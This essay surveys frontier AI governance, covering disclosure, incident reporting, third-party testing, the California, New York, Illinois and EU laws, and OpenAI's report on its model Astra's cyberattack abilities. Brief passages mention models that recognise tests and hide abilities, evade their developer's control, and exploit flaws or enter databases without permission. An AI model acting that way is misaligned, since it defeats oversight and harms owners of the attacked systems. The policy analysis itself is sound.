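# Capability disclosure, incident reporting and third-party testing as first steps in governing frontier AI

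## The three measures and where they came from

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, agreements and company practices that deal with the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of what governments have adopted or negotiated includes three measures. The company that builds a model discloses what the model can do and reports certain failures and accidents to a public office, and people outside the company test the model. All three measures give information to people outside the company, and none requires the company to get permission before training or releasing a model.

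A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current limit of capability. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so American state lawmakers use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Their laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine that performs a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many. The count includes later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The developer is the company that trains the model, not a business that only hosts it or builds a product on it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains this distinction for New York.

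In capability disclosure, a developer tells the public or a government what its model can do and how it assessed the model. Like a food manufacturer printing a nutrition label, the developer measures its own product, and readers have to take its word for most of the results. Developers disclose mainly through system cards and safety frameworks. A system card accompanies a particular model and gives its test results and safety assessment. A safety framework is a standing policy on which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them.

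Under incident reporting, an AI developer notifies a public office after something has gone wrong with one of its models. Similarly, when an airliner loses an engine or strays onto an occupied runway, the operator has to tell the aviation authority, and investigators compare that report with others to find causes that no single airline would notice. Aviation reporting is somewhat broader, because airlines also report close calls in which nobody was harmed, whereas most of the events on the American states' lists for AI involve death, injury or very large losses.

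In third-party testing, a body outside the developer measures a model's abilities or behavior. It works roughly like a car crash test, in which a laboratory tests a car and publishes a rating. A poor rating may hurt sales, but the car stays on the market. The laboratory can buy the car from a dealer, while anyone who wants to test an unreleased AI model depends on the developer for access. An audit is an outside check of whether a developer's practices match its safety framework or the law, though people sometimes use the word for third-party testing too. An auditor reads records and questions staff, and doesn't have to test the model.

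### From disclosure to a pause

A low-intensity measure is a rule or practice that produces information for others without requiring developers to get permission to train or release a model. The more intensive a measure is, the fewer decisions it leaves to the developer.

| Measure | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability disclosure and incident reporting | Keeping silent, or misleading people, about the matters on the list | California, since January 2026 |
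| Third-party testing | Nothing while it is voluntary; if compulsory, releasing a model that no outsider has tested | The EU's Code of Practice, with exceptions |
| Mandatory audit | Going without a regular outside check of the company's practices | Illinois, from January 2028 |
| Pre-release approval | Releasing a model before a public body has cleared it | An idea that the White House explored in spring 2026, before it settled on a voluntary scheme |
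| Licensing | Training or running frontier models without a license, which the issuing body can withdraw | OpenAI's proposal of 2023 |
| Pause | Training any model above a stated level while the pause lasts | The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 |

The largest step is from audits to approval, because approval lets a public body block a release. A developer with a damning audit report can still release its next model, though it risks a fine. The series of measures becomes a graduated regime when the rules state in advance which findings move developers up to a stronger measure.

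Two of the American laws come closer to requiring permission than most summaries suggest. Under the final text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the supervising office's costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains nearly the same condition. But the statement's listed contents in both statutes are company names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. Neither statute mentions the model's abilities here or gives the office grounds to refuse a statement because of them, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for companies of this size. In practice, the condition creates a register of developers and does very little to restrict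 them.

### Origins, 2023 to 2025

The public debate began with licensing, one of the strictest options. In 2023 OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine bills, codes and pledges by the Washington think tank CSIS. Governments obtained much milder measures that year. In July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The commitments had no legal force, but they included two of the three measures. The companies promised to let outsiders take part in testing their systems before release and to report publicly on what the systems could and could not do.

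Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, made part of this mandatory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies that trained models using more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, their safety test results, and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, to the Department of Commerce. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, but CSIS still counts its threshold as the reference point for most state bills.

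Safety frameworks entered international politics at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. By CSIS's count, twenty companies signed commitments to publish such frameworks, to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk in them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The pledge was again voluntary, but it helped establish the frameworks that state legislators later made compulsory.

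California first tried to go further than these three measures with State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million worth of computing. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected in part that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

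Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report of June 2025 put the weight on transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, set out to implement that report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called the bill's approach "very light-touch", and it had grown lighter on the way. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had:

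- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- narrowed some categories of reportable incident to events that actually cause harm;
- moved risk assessments of models in internal use (use inside the company, before or without public release) from public disclosure to confidential filings.

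Anthropic supported SB 53, and two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states. His objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

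CSIS concludes that in these years the most demanding bills failed and those that resembled existing industry practice became law, which fits the California record well. The laws are therefore weak evidence of how much oversight frontier models need, because what companies already did and what they would accept shaped the content. The texts resemble one another partly because the same people worked on several of them. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for instance, co-wrote the California report and was a vice chair of a working group on the EU's Code of Practice.

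### The four laws

Three American states and the European Union now have statutes that require disclosure and incident reporting from frontier developers.

| Law | Dates of effect | Who is covered | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Office of Emergency Services |
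| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | The same two groups | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | The same two groups | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or of smaller models that the EU designates | The European Commission's AI Office |

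The state laws divide developers into two groups. Any company that meets the computing threshold is a "frontier developer" and must report incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. A small, well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore train a model as capable as any on the market and have to tell the public little more than the model's intended uses.

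All three states direct these duties at the same narrow class of danger. The definition of "catastrophic risk", as it stands in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

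- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois repeat this almost word for word.

Two versions of New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) are in circulation. The legislature passed the first in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a law firm's note from that July, describes a spending test under which a company had to have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, but negotiated a further bill to amend it, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act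 for Frontier AI Models*. The second bill repealed the original article and replaced it with one that uses California's thresholds instead of the spending test. According to CSIS, the first version's requirement to use third-party evaluators and its protections for whistleblowers were also dropped before the final version.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, which neither California nor New York requires (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The rules on incident reporting, whistleblower protections and filing disclosure statements take effect in January 2027, a year before those on frameworks and audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states together have set a de facto national standard, since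 frontier developers operate in all of them. That seems right for disclosure and reporting, where the laws' texts are nearly interchangeable. The audit rule could have a similar reach from 2028, although only Illinois would require it. Congress has not replaced these laws with a federal one.

The AI Act goes further than the American laws. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The most demanding duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The AI Office can also designate a smaller model if it judges the risk to be systemic. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice,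 which the Commission published in July 2025, spells out how a company can fulfill them. The Code also covers risks that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

It is hard to say exactly how much the factor of ten matters, because developers seldom publish how much computation they use in training. In May 2026, CSIS checked estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, and found three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch can only count models for which it has enough clues to make an estimate, so three is best read as a minimum. Whether a company falls under the state laws may therefore depend on a number that only the company knows. California's statute partly addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend,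 by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. The department must also consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

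## The case for gathering information before restricting anything

Developers know far more than any public office about their models, including how much computation went into them and what they can do, though even developers are often unsure how dangerous those abilities are. Supporters of low-intensity measures want governments to narrow this gap before deciding on restrictions. They draw on the older ideas that a regulator gets more cooperation if it starts gently and that information is worth gathering when it could change a decision.

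### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, contains the best-known version of the idea that regulators should start gently. The book arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid. At the base, where most enforcement takes place, an inspector points out a problem and tries to persuade the company to fix it. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter. The next steps are civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspending the company's license and, at the top, revoking it permanently. When a company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

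Starting with persuasion makes practical sense because it takes few resources and many companies will comply, either to protect their reputation or because the people who run them want to obey the law. Punishing these companies for a first mistake makes them resentful and teaches them to hide problems. Other companies comply only when it is profitable, and persuasion works on them only because the regulator can do something harsher. A regulator that can take away a license rarely has to, while one that can impose only small fines has little leverage. California has little room to escalate under SB 53, since the law's top fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be subject to its full duties.

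Lobel (2025), in *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, applies the pyramid to AI. Her taxonomy ranges from softer to harder regulation and from collaboration between government and companies to open conflict. She holds that the right mix depends on the context, and she treats the range as neither binary nor static. She also asks regulators to attend to skills, market competition and infrastructure, and to invest in research, none of which a ladder of sanctions covers. Lobel classifies the whole set of tools a government might use, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite describe how to respond to one company's conduct over time.

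In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, the regulator escalates when a company misbehaves. Many proposals for frontier AI also escalate in steps, but the usual concern is that a model will prove dangerous, which can happen even when its developer has reported everything honestly and on time. SB 53 still responds to misconduct, and the grounds for a fine described in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) don't depend on how dangerous the model is. A large developer risks a fine if it fails to publish the required documents, makes materially false statements about its compliance or fails to report an incident.

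The two kinds of escalation also have opposite effects on a company's incentive to be honest. When a regulator escalates over misconduct, a company can avoid tougher measures by admitting a fault and correcting it. But when a regulator escalates over danger, a company that finds and reports an alarming ability in its own model brings the restriction on itself, so it has a commercial incentive to test less thoroughly. A regime that responds to danger therefore can't rely on the developer's word alone and needs evidence from outside the company, or some protection for those who report.

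### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

The argument from uncertainty starts with what the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for better evidence, AI capabilities may advance suddenly and leave it no time to prevent the harm.

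*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report behind SB 53, starts from this dilemma. It follows the international review in separating harms with clear evidence, such as scams, biased decisions and privacy violations, from those where the evidence is growing but unclear, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The American state laws address this second group. Looking at the same evidence, some experts think these risks are decades away, while others think society-wide harm could come within months.

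The report recommends policies that produce evidence: public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful events. A mistaken reporting rule does much less harm than a mistaken ban, and the information collected in the meantime improves the next decision. The report calls this approach "trust but verify", meaning that lawmakers rely on what developers know about their own models but arrange for other people to check it. It argues that outside evaluators number in the thousands, notice different problems from a company's own staff because they come from a wider range of backgrounds, and have no commercial stake in the results. To address the fear of reporting, it cites American aviation, where people who volunteer safety reports get limited immunity from enforcement.

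Bommasani and colleagues support the "verify" half with two cases in which companies knew about a danger and the public didn't. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research and paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company called such projections speculative. They add that they don't accuse AI companies of the same motives, but the comparison illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to tell an honest assurance from a dishonest one when one side holds nearly all the data.

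The authors also argue that policymakers can have evidence of a danger before it causes harm, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. Besides actual harm, they count simulations, comparisons with other industries and adversarial testing as evidence. Their position is more demanding than waiting to see what happens, because a bad enough test result could justify action before anyone gets hurt.

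Another argument for gathering information first is that restrictions can make it harder to obtain. *AI Regulation*, an academic study of four common regulatory proposals, gives the example of a limit on large language models meant to stop bioweapon instructions from spreading. People who want the instructions could turn to smaller or proprietary models, and the authorities would no longer know how far the knowledge had spread. They might also fail to notice gaps in other safeguards, such as poor laboratory security. The example works best against rules that people can easily evade, and has less force against a rule for the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model.

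In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) presented SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating" measures, with requirements whose details companies can fill in as good practice develops. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) observe that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed now have documented cases, because models have exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. They still defend gathering information first, and describe SB 53 as a critical first step that will inform the further policies that should follow.

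The Carnegie report also warns that California's first choices in implementation, on which companies to cover, how detailed a safety framework must be and how to sort incoming incident reports, will shape its policy for years. The Carnegie report builds on the California Report more than it independently assesses it. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report, belonged to the Carnegie report's writing group.

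### What a test is worth

A small calculation shows when it pays to gather information first. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the government does nothing, it will cause 100 units of harm. A strict rule would prevent all of that harm, but the resulting delays and lost products would cause 15 units of harm whether or not the model is dangerous.

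Without further information, the government faces an expected loss of 10 (10% of 100) if it imposes no rule and a loss of 15 if it imposes the rule. No rule is the better choice, even though one model in ten will do great harm.

Now suppose that someone can test the model first. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones, and the government imposes the rule only after an alarm. The result is easiest to follow with 1,000 such models, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe:

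- The test flags 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones, 170 in all.
- The rule applies to those 170 models, at a cost of 170 × 15 = 2,550.
- The other 20 dangerous models get through and cause harm of 20 × 100 = 2,000.
- The total is 4,550, or 4.55 per model.

The government should restrict the models that the test flags and leave the others alone. Of the 170 flagged models, 80 are dangerous, or 47%, so leaving one alone would mean an expected harm of 47, well above the 15 that the rule costs. Of the 830 cleared models, only 20 are dangerous, or 2.4%, so the rule would cost more than the harm it prevents. Using the test reduces the expected loss from 10 to 4.55, so a government should be willing to pay up to 5.45 for it, a little over a third of what the strict rule costs.

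The test is worth much less if models hide their abilities, and researchers have found that models can often recognize when someone is testing them. Suppose the test then catches only 30% of the dangerous models, with as many false alarms as before. It flags 30 dangerous and 90 safe models, and the rule costs 120 × 15 = 1,800. The 70 dangerous models it misses cause 7,000 in harm. The loss per model is 8.8, so the value of the test falls from 5.45 to 1.2. If it caught fewer than about 16% of dangerous models, an alarm would carry so little information that the government should ignore it.

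| Situation | Harm from dangerous models | Cost of the strict rule | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, no rule | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No test, rule for every model | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Test catches 80% | 2 | 2.55 | 4.55 |
| Test catches 30% | 7 | 1.80 | 8.80 |
| Test catches 80%, but the government cannot act on it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the last row, the test is just as accurate, but every dangerous model still reaches the public, so the cost of the test is wasted. The obstacle could be a lack of legal power or a lack of people who understand the results. *AI Regulation* predicts that every form of AI regulation will depend on expertise inside government, and notes that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022.

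The starting probability that a model is dangerous also matters. If it is above 15%, a government with no test should restrict every model. At 20%, that blanket rule produces a loss of 15 per model, while using the better test and restricting only the flagged models reduces the loss to 7.6. Here the makers of safe models benefit most from testing, because it releases them from a rule they would otherwise face. With the weaker test, a model that passes still has about a 16% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 15% threshold, so the government should restrict it anyway and may as well skip the test. The case for gathering information first therefore depends on two disputable claims: that danger is fairly unlikely so far, and that the tests are accurate enough for a pass to justify leaving a model unrestricted.

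The other unstated assumption is that the rule takes effect before any harm occurs. If half of the harm occurs first, the loss with the better test is 8.55 instead of 4.55. When the first sign of danger is a harmful event, incident reporting can only lead to a rule after some harm has occurred. A government could also reasonably assign a catastrophe a loss greater than 100, especially if it is irreversible, and would then have to impose the strict rule at a lower probability.

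### Objections to starting with information

Some critics fear that disclosure will replace action. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, faults the California law because it does not require developers to reduce the risks they disclose. *Against AI Half Measures* criticizes American policy more broadly for equating audits, assessments and certifications with accountability, when they are only a bare minimum.

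Bommasani and colleagues call this worry "transparency washing". They reply that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and civil society, as well as the government, press for change, and that officials should have a concrete plan for using what they learn. The second point matters more, because a test has no value in the calculation when nobody can act on its result.

Their own account of tobacco also gives the critics a strong example of a mild duty to inform displacing stronger measures. The first federal regulation of the industry, in 1966, required one line on cigarette packs stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that line in place of something stronger, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota, and weak federal rules then overrode states that wanted to do more. The same could happen with AI if Congress adopted a disclosure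 law that barred the states from going further.

Another objection is that competition is a much bigger problem than ignorance. Kolt (2024) observes that leading laboratories are under heavy pressure to outpace their rivals and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. A company in that position may knowingly take a risk because a rival would otherwise get ahead. Telling the public about the risk does not change the competitive pressure or who bears the cost of the harm.

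The California Report answers that disclosure changes what companies compete on. Once outsiders have verified each developer's safety practices, a company with weak ones is easy to spot, and the industry may enter a "race to the top". This is plausible when buyers themselves are at risk, as with cars and crash ratings. It is much less plausible for a catastrophe, because most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer, and customers have little reason to pay more to protect strangers.

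Changing who pays for harm would address Kolt's point more directly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorize private bodies to certify developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This would give companies a financial reason to meet a higher standard, though the public would give up some of its power to sue. Kolt's argument shows that information alone will not make developers slow down, but information is still useful because a government doesn't need to win customers as the companies do and can act on what it learns.

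People who favor less regulation worry that early rules will be hard to change. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a pattern in which new technologies provoke fear and then legislation, which protects established companies and leaves behind "bespoke but brittle rules". The article recommends the general tools of the common law, which courts can adapt case by case. Ball gives a reason to expect AI rules to be brittle. A threshold based on training computation covers today's frontier models, but within a few years it will also cover ordinary models from small firms, and it can miss models built with new methods. Several thresholds failed to capture the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to reinforcement learning after the main training run. Ball would prefer rules that apply to companies rather than to individual models.

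The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that waiting has option value while information is still arriving, because a rule that is hard to repeal gives up the option of writing a better one later. ICLE calls its policy "strategic forbearance" and says this means actively gathering information. Its model is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which required operators of private spaceflights to tell passengers about the risks in writing, disclose their vehicles' safety records and obtain informed consent. The Federal Aviation Administration could not issue safety regulations for these flights until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. A commercial space industry developed in the meantime, and the agency now has flight data to base its rules on.

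The precedent partly supports low-intensity measures, because disclosure came first and a serious incident could end the waiting period early. But the agency kept its power to license launches and enforce safety standards for the general public, which made the regime stricter than anything American states require of AI developers. The waiting period also applied to passengers who had agreed to the risk, whereas most people a dangerous AI model might harm have not agreed to it.

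A government that declines to act can also become locked in, just like one that acts too early. Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as their example of early choices that last. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and in 1988 a student's program got loose and compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. The basic weaknesses persisted as the network grew, and by the time it became commercial, the chance to secure its foundations had passed. LawAI, a legal research institute, uses the term "radical optionality" for policies that try to avoid both kinds of lock-in. Reporting rules fit that aim better than technical mandates do, because a legislature can change a reporting form without anyone having to redesign a model. To address Ball's point about thresholds, lawmakers can review the numbers regularly or choose a different measure.

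Finally, reporting costs money and can expose secrets. ICLE cites an estimate by the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. Those laws reach almost any company that holds customer data, so the estimate is little help in predicting the cost of rules for a handful of frontier developers. The more general worry that fixed legal costs burden small firms most is a good reason to exempt those firms from the heavier duties, as the state AI laws do.

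Bommasani and colleagues also address the other drawbacks of disclosure. Developers already produce much of the information for their own use, so sharing it is fairly cheap. They can publish facts that competitors already know and give commercially sensitive ones to the government in confidence. General findings about risks are safe to publish, but anyone who finds a specific vulnerability should warn those who can fix it before publishing it.

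In the United States, a duty to publish may also count as compelled speech, and courts are more likely to uphold it when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A test score fits that description better than a company's estimate of catastrophic risk. Overall, the paper argues that the industry has disclosed so little that it could reveal considerably more without giving up anything of value. It cites a 2024 index on which major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

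This seems right for summaries and general results, but less so for more detailed disclosures, because the details of a biological weapons test that are most useful to regulators may also be the most useful to an attacker. Confidential filing helps only if the government can keep the files secure. Reporting systems can also be expensive for the government to run. Estimates put the cost of running the federal cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident reporting in the billions of dollars over ten years, though that system covers many more companies than a frontier AI law would.

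### Whether transparency is enough for now

Many who accept these arguments conclude that governments should stop at transparency for now. Senator Wiener, SB 53's author, took roughly this position in February 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), he thought the law would make a good national standard and that one month was too short to judge its effects. He also predicted that the audit requirement could return under California's next governor. ICLE would stop earlier and rely on existing law against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products. It wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design, develop and train models, which would probably include much of SB 53.

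Both positions depend on a judgment about present conditions, and the evidence for that judgment has changed. In the calculation, documented intrusions by AI models raise the probability of danger, and any sign that models behave differently when tested lowers the value of a clean result. Both changes make it harder to defend relying on transparency alone.

Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024 but has since changed his position. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on November 18 he recommended state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. None of these proposals is law, and Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on December 7.

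A government that decides to wait could at least say in advance what would end the wait. The spaceflight law that ICLE admires set a date for the wait to end and made an exception for serious incidents. SB 53 provides for yearly reviews of its definitions but specifies no date or finding that would bring stronger duties into force.

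## What developers disclose about their own models

Most of what outsiders know about a new frontier model comes from its developer, which chooses the tests, runs most of them, interprets the results and writes the report. These disclosures are useful evidence, but the developer has a financial interest in what they show because it earns money when the model sells.

When a developer reports on its own model, an admission against its own interests is more believable than a reassurance. It is also easier to prove that a model can do something than that it can't. One successful cyberattack shows that the model is capable of it, but many failed attempts may only mean that the testers put too little effort into drawing out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation.

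### What the rules require

The three state laws and the EU's Code of Practice ask for similar documents but send them to different readers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published and reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days | Published, from January 2027 | Published, from January 2028 | Full text to the AI Office; a summary published where needed to assess or reduce risk |
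| Report at release | Published before or at release | As in California | As in California | Full report to the AI Office, normally by release; a summary published on the same condition |
| Risk assessment | Summary in the release report; separate summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services | Same two parts, with internal-use summaries sent to the state | Same two parts, with internal-use summaries sent to the state | Included in the report to the AI Office |
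| Outside testers | Developer states how far they took part, but need not use any | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Required, with exceptions, for example if the developer can find no qualified tester |
| Redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security; the developer describes and justifies each kind | Much the same grounds | Much the same grounds | None for the AI Office; public summaries can omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |

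California's law lists the topics that a safety framework must address, such as how the company recognizes a dangerous capability and how it protects a model's weights, but the company decides how to address each one. A large developer must "write, implement, and comply with" its framework, in the words of an analysis for the California Legislature. The company's promises become legal duties, so a company that promises little takes on few such duties.

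Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers who already put the required information in a system card comply with SB 53's requirement to publish a report at release, so this requirement creates little new work for them. The firm adds that the EU's rules instead require developers to send disclosures directly to regulators. This lets European officials see material that would be unsafe to publish. California's approach lets rivals, journalists and academics look for mistakes in what companies publish.

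In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt and co-authors proposed a more detailed way to divide disclosures among readers. Developers would report safety-critical information to government, other developers and independent experts, including how they build and use their models, what dangers they have found and what they are doing about them. Each group would receive the information it could act on, and the most sensitive details would go to the fewest people. For example, another developer could check its own models for a newly discovered danger, and an outside biologist could judge whether a worrying answer would work in a laboratory. Kolt and co-authors expected reporting to begin voluntarily and become compulsory as governments learned to handle the information.

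Three states and the EU now require developers to disclose information to the government, and the states also require public disclosure. None of these laws requires a developer to warn its competitors about a danger, and independent experts mostly see only what the public sees unless the developer gives them more access. No state law replaces the duty to report plans for large training runs under Biden's executive order, which ended with the order. In the EU, however, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold.

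### Confidential summaries of internal use

A developer may use a model inside the company for months before releasing it, or may never release it. SB 53's release report doesn't cover that period, so the law also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they have told the state about. The office must provide a confidential channel for these summaries, and the California Legislature's digest of the bill lists them as exempt from the state's Public Records Act.

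The duty applies to "any assessment" the developer makes, but the law sets no minimum number of assessments and does not list which tests to run. A company that runs one easy test and finds nothing can lawfully file a short, reassuring summary, while a company that runs twenty evaluations must summarize all twenty results, some of them probably worrying.

The safety framework limits this problem somewhat, because it has to explain how the company assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and the company has to follow it. But the company also decides how demanding the framework is. The office would provide a better safeguard if it compared the summaries and asked each developer why it didn't run a test that its competitors ran. Since the summaries are confidential, nobody outside government can make that comparison, and its quality will depend on the expertise of an agency that mostly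 handles earthquakes and wildfires.

Confidentiality makes a company more likely to write frankly about weaknesses in its internal controls, because attackers and rivals won't read about them. But it also means the public can't tell whether the state has received a detailed warning or only generalities.

### OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's announcement about its model Astra is a recent example of a developer reporting a danger in its own product. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company wrote that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It based this on a few days of internal test results and on expert assessments. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model did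 reach that level, and it released Astra two days later.

A model is Critical under the framework if it can either find flaws and build working "zero-day" exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit does something the software's owner has forbidden by using a flaw that its makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra defenses. The definition contains no scores, so someone has to decide whether a given set of results satisfies it.

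OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) first presents results from automated benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and the graders look for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running commands of the model's choice. The model earns full marks for a flaw if it runs such commands in any attempt.

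OpenAI warned that this score may be inflated because Astra's training data could have included information about the flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different V8 flaw from a later year and used it to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

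Astra also outscored Sol on two other tests. In SRE-Bench, the model has to work out how compiled programs function without seeing their source code. With four attempts per program, Astra fully solved 99.2% of 262 challenges and Sol solved 68.7%. In Sandbox Bench, an internal test that uses software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one.

The most direct evidence comes from trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a goal, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could step in for safety and check results, but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the defenses in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another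 12 hours. In a similar trial on an operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

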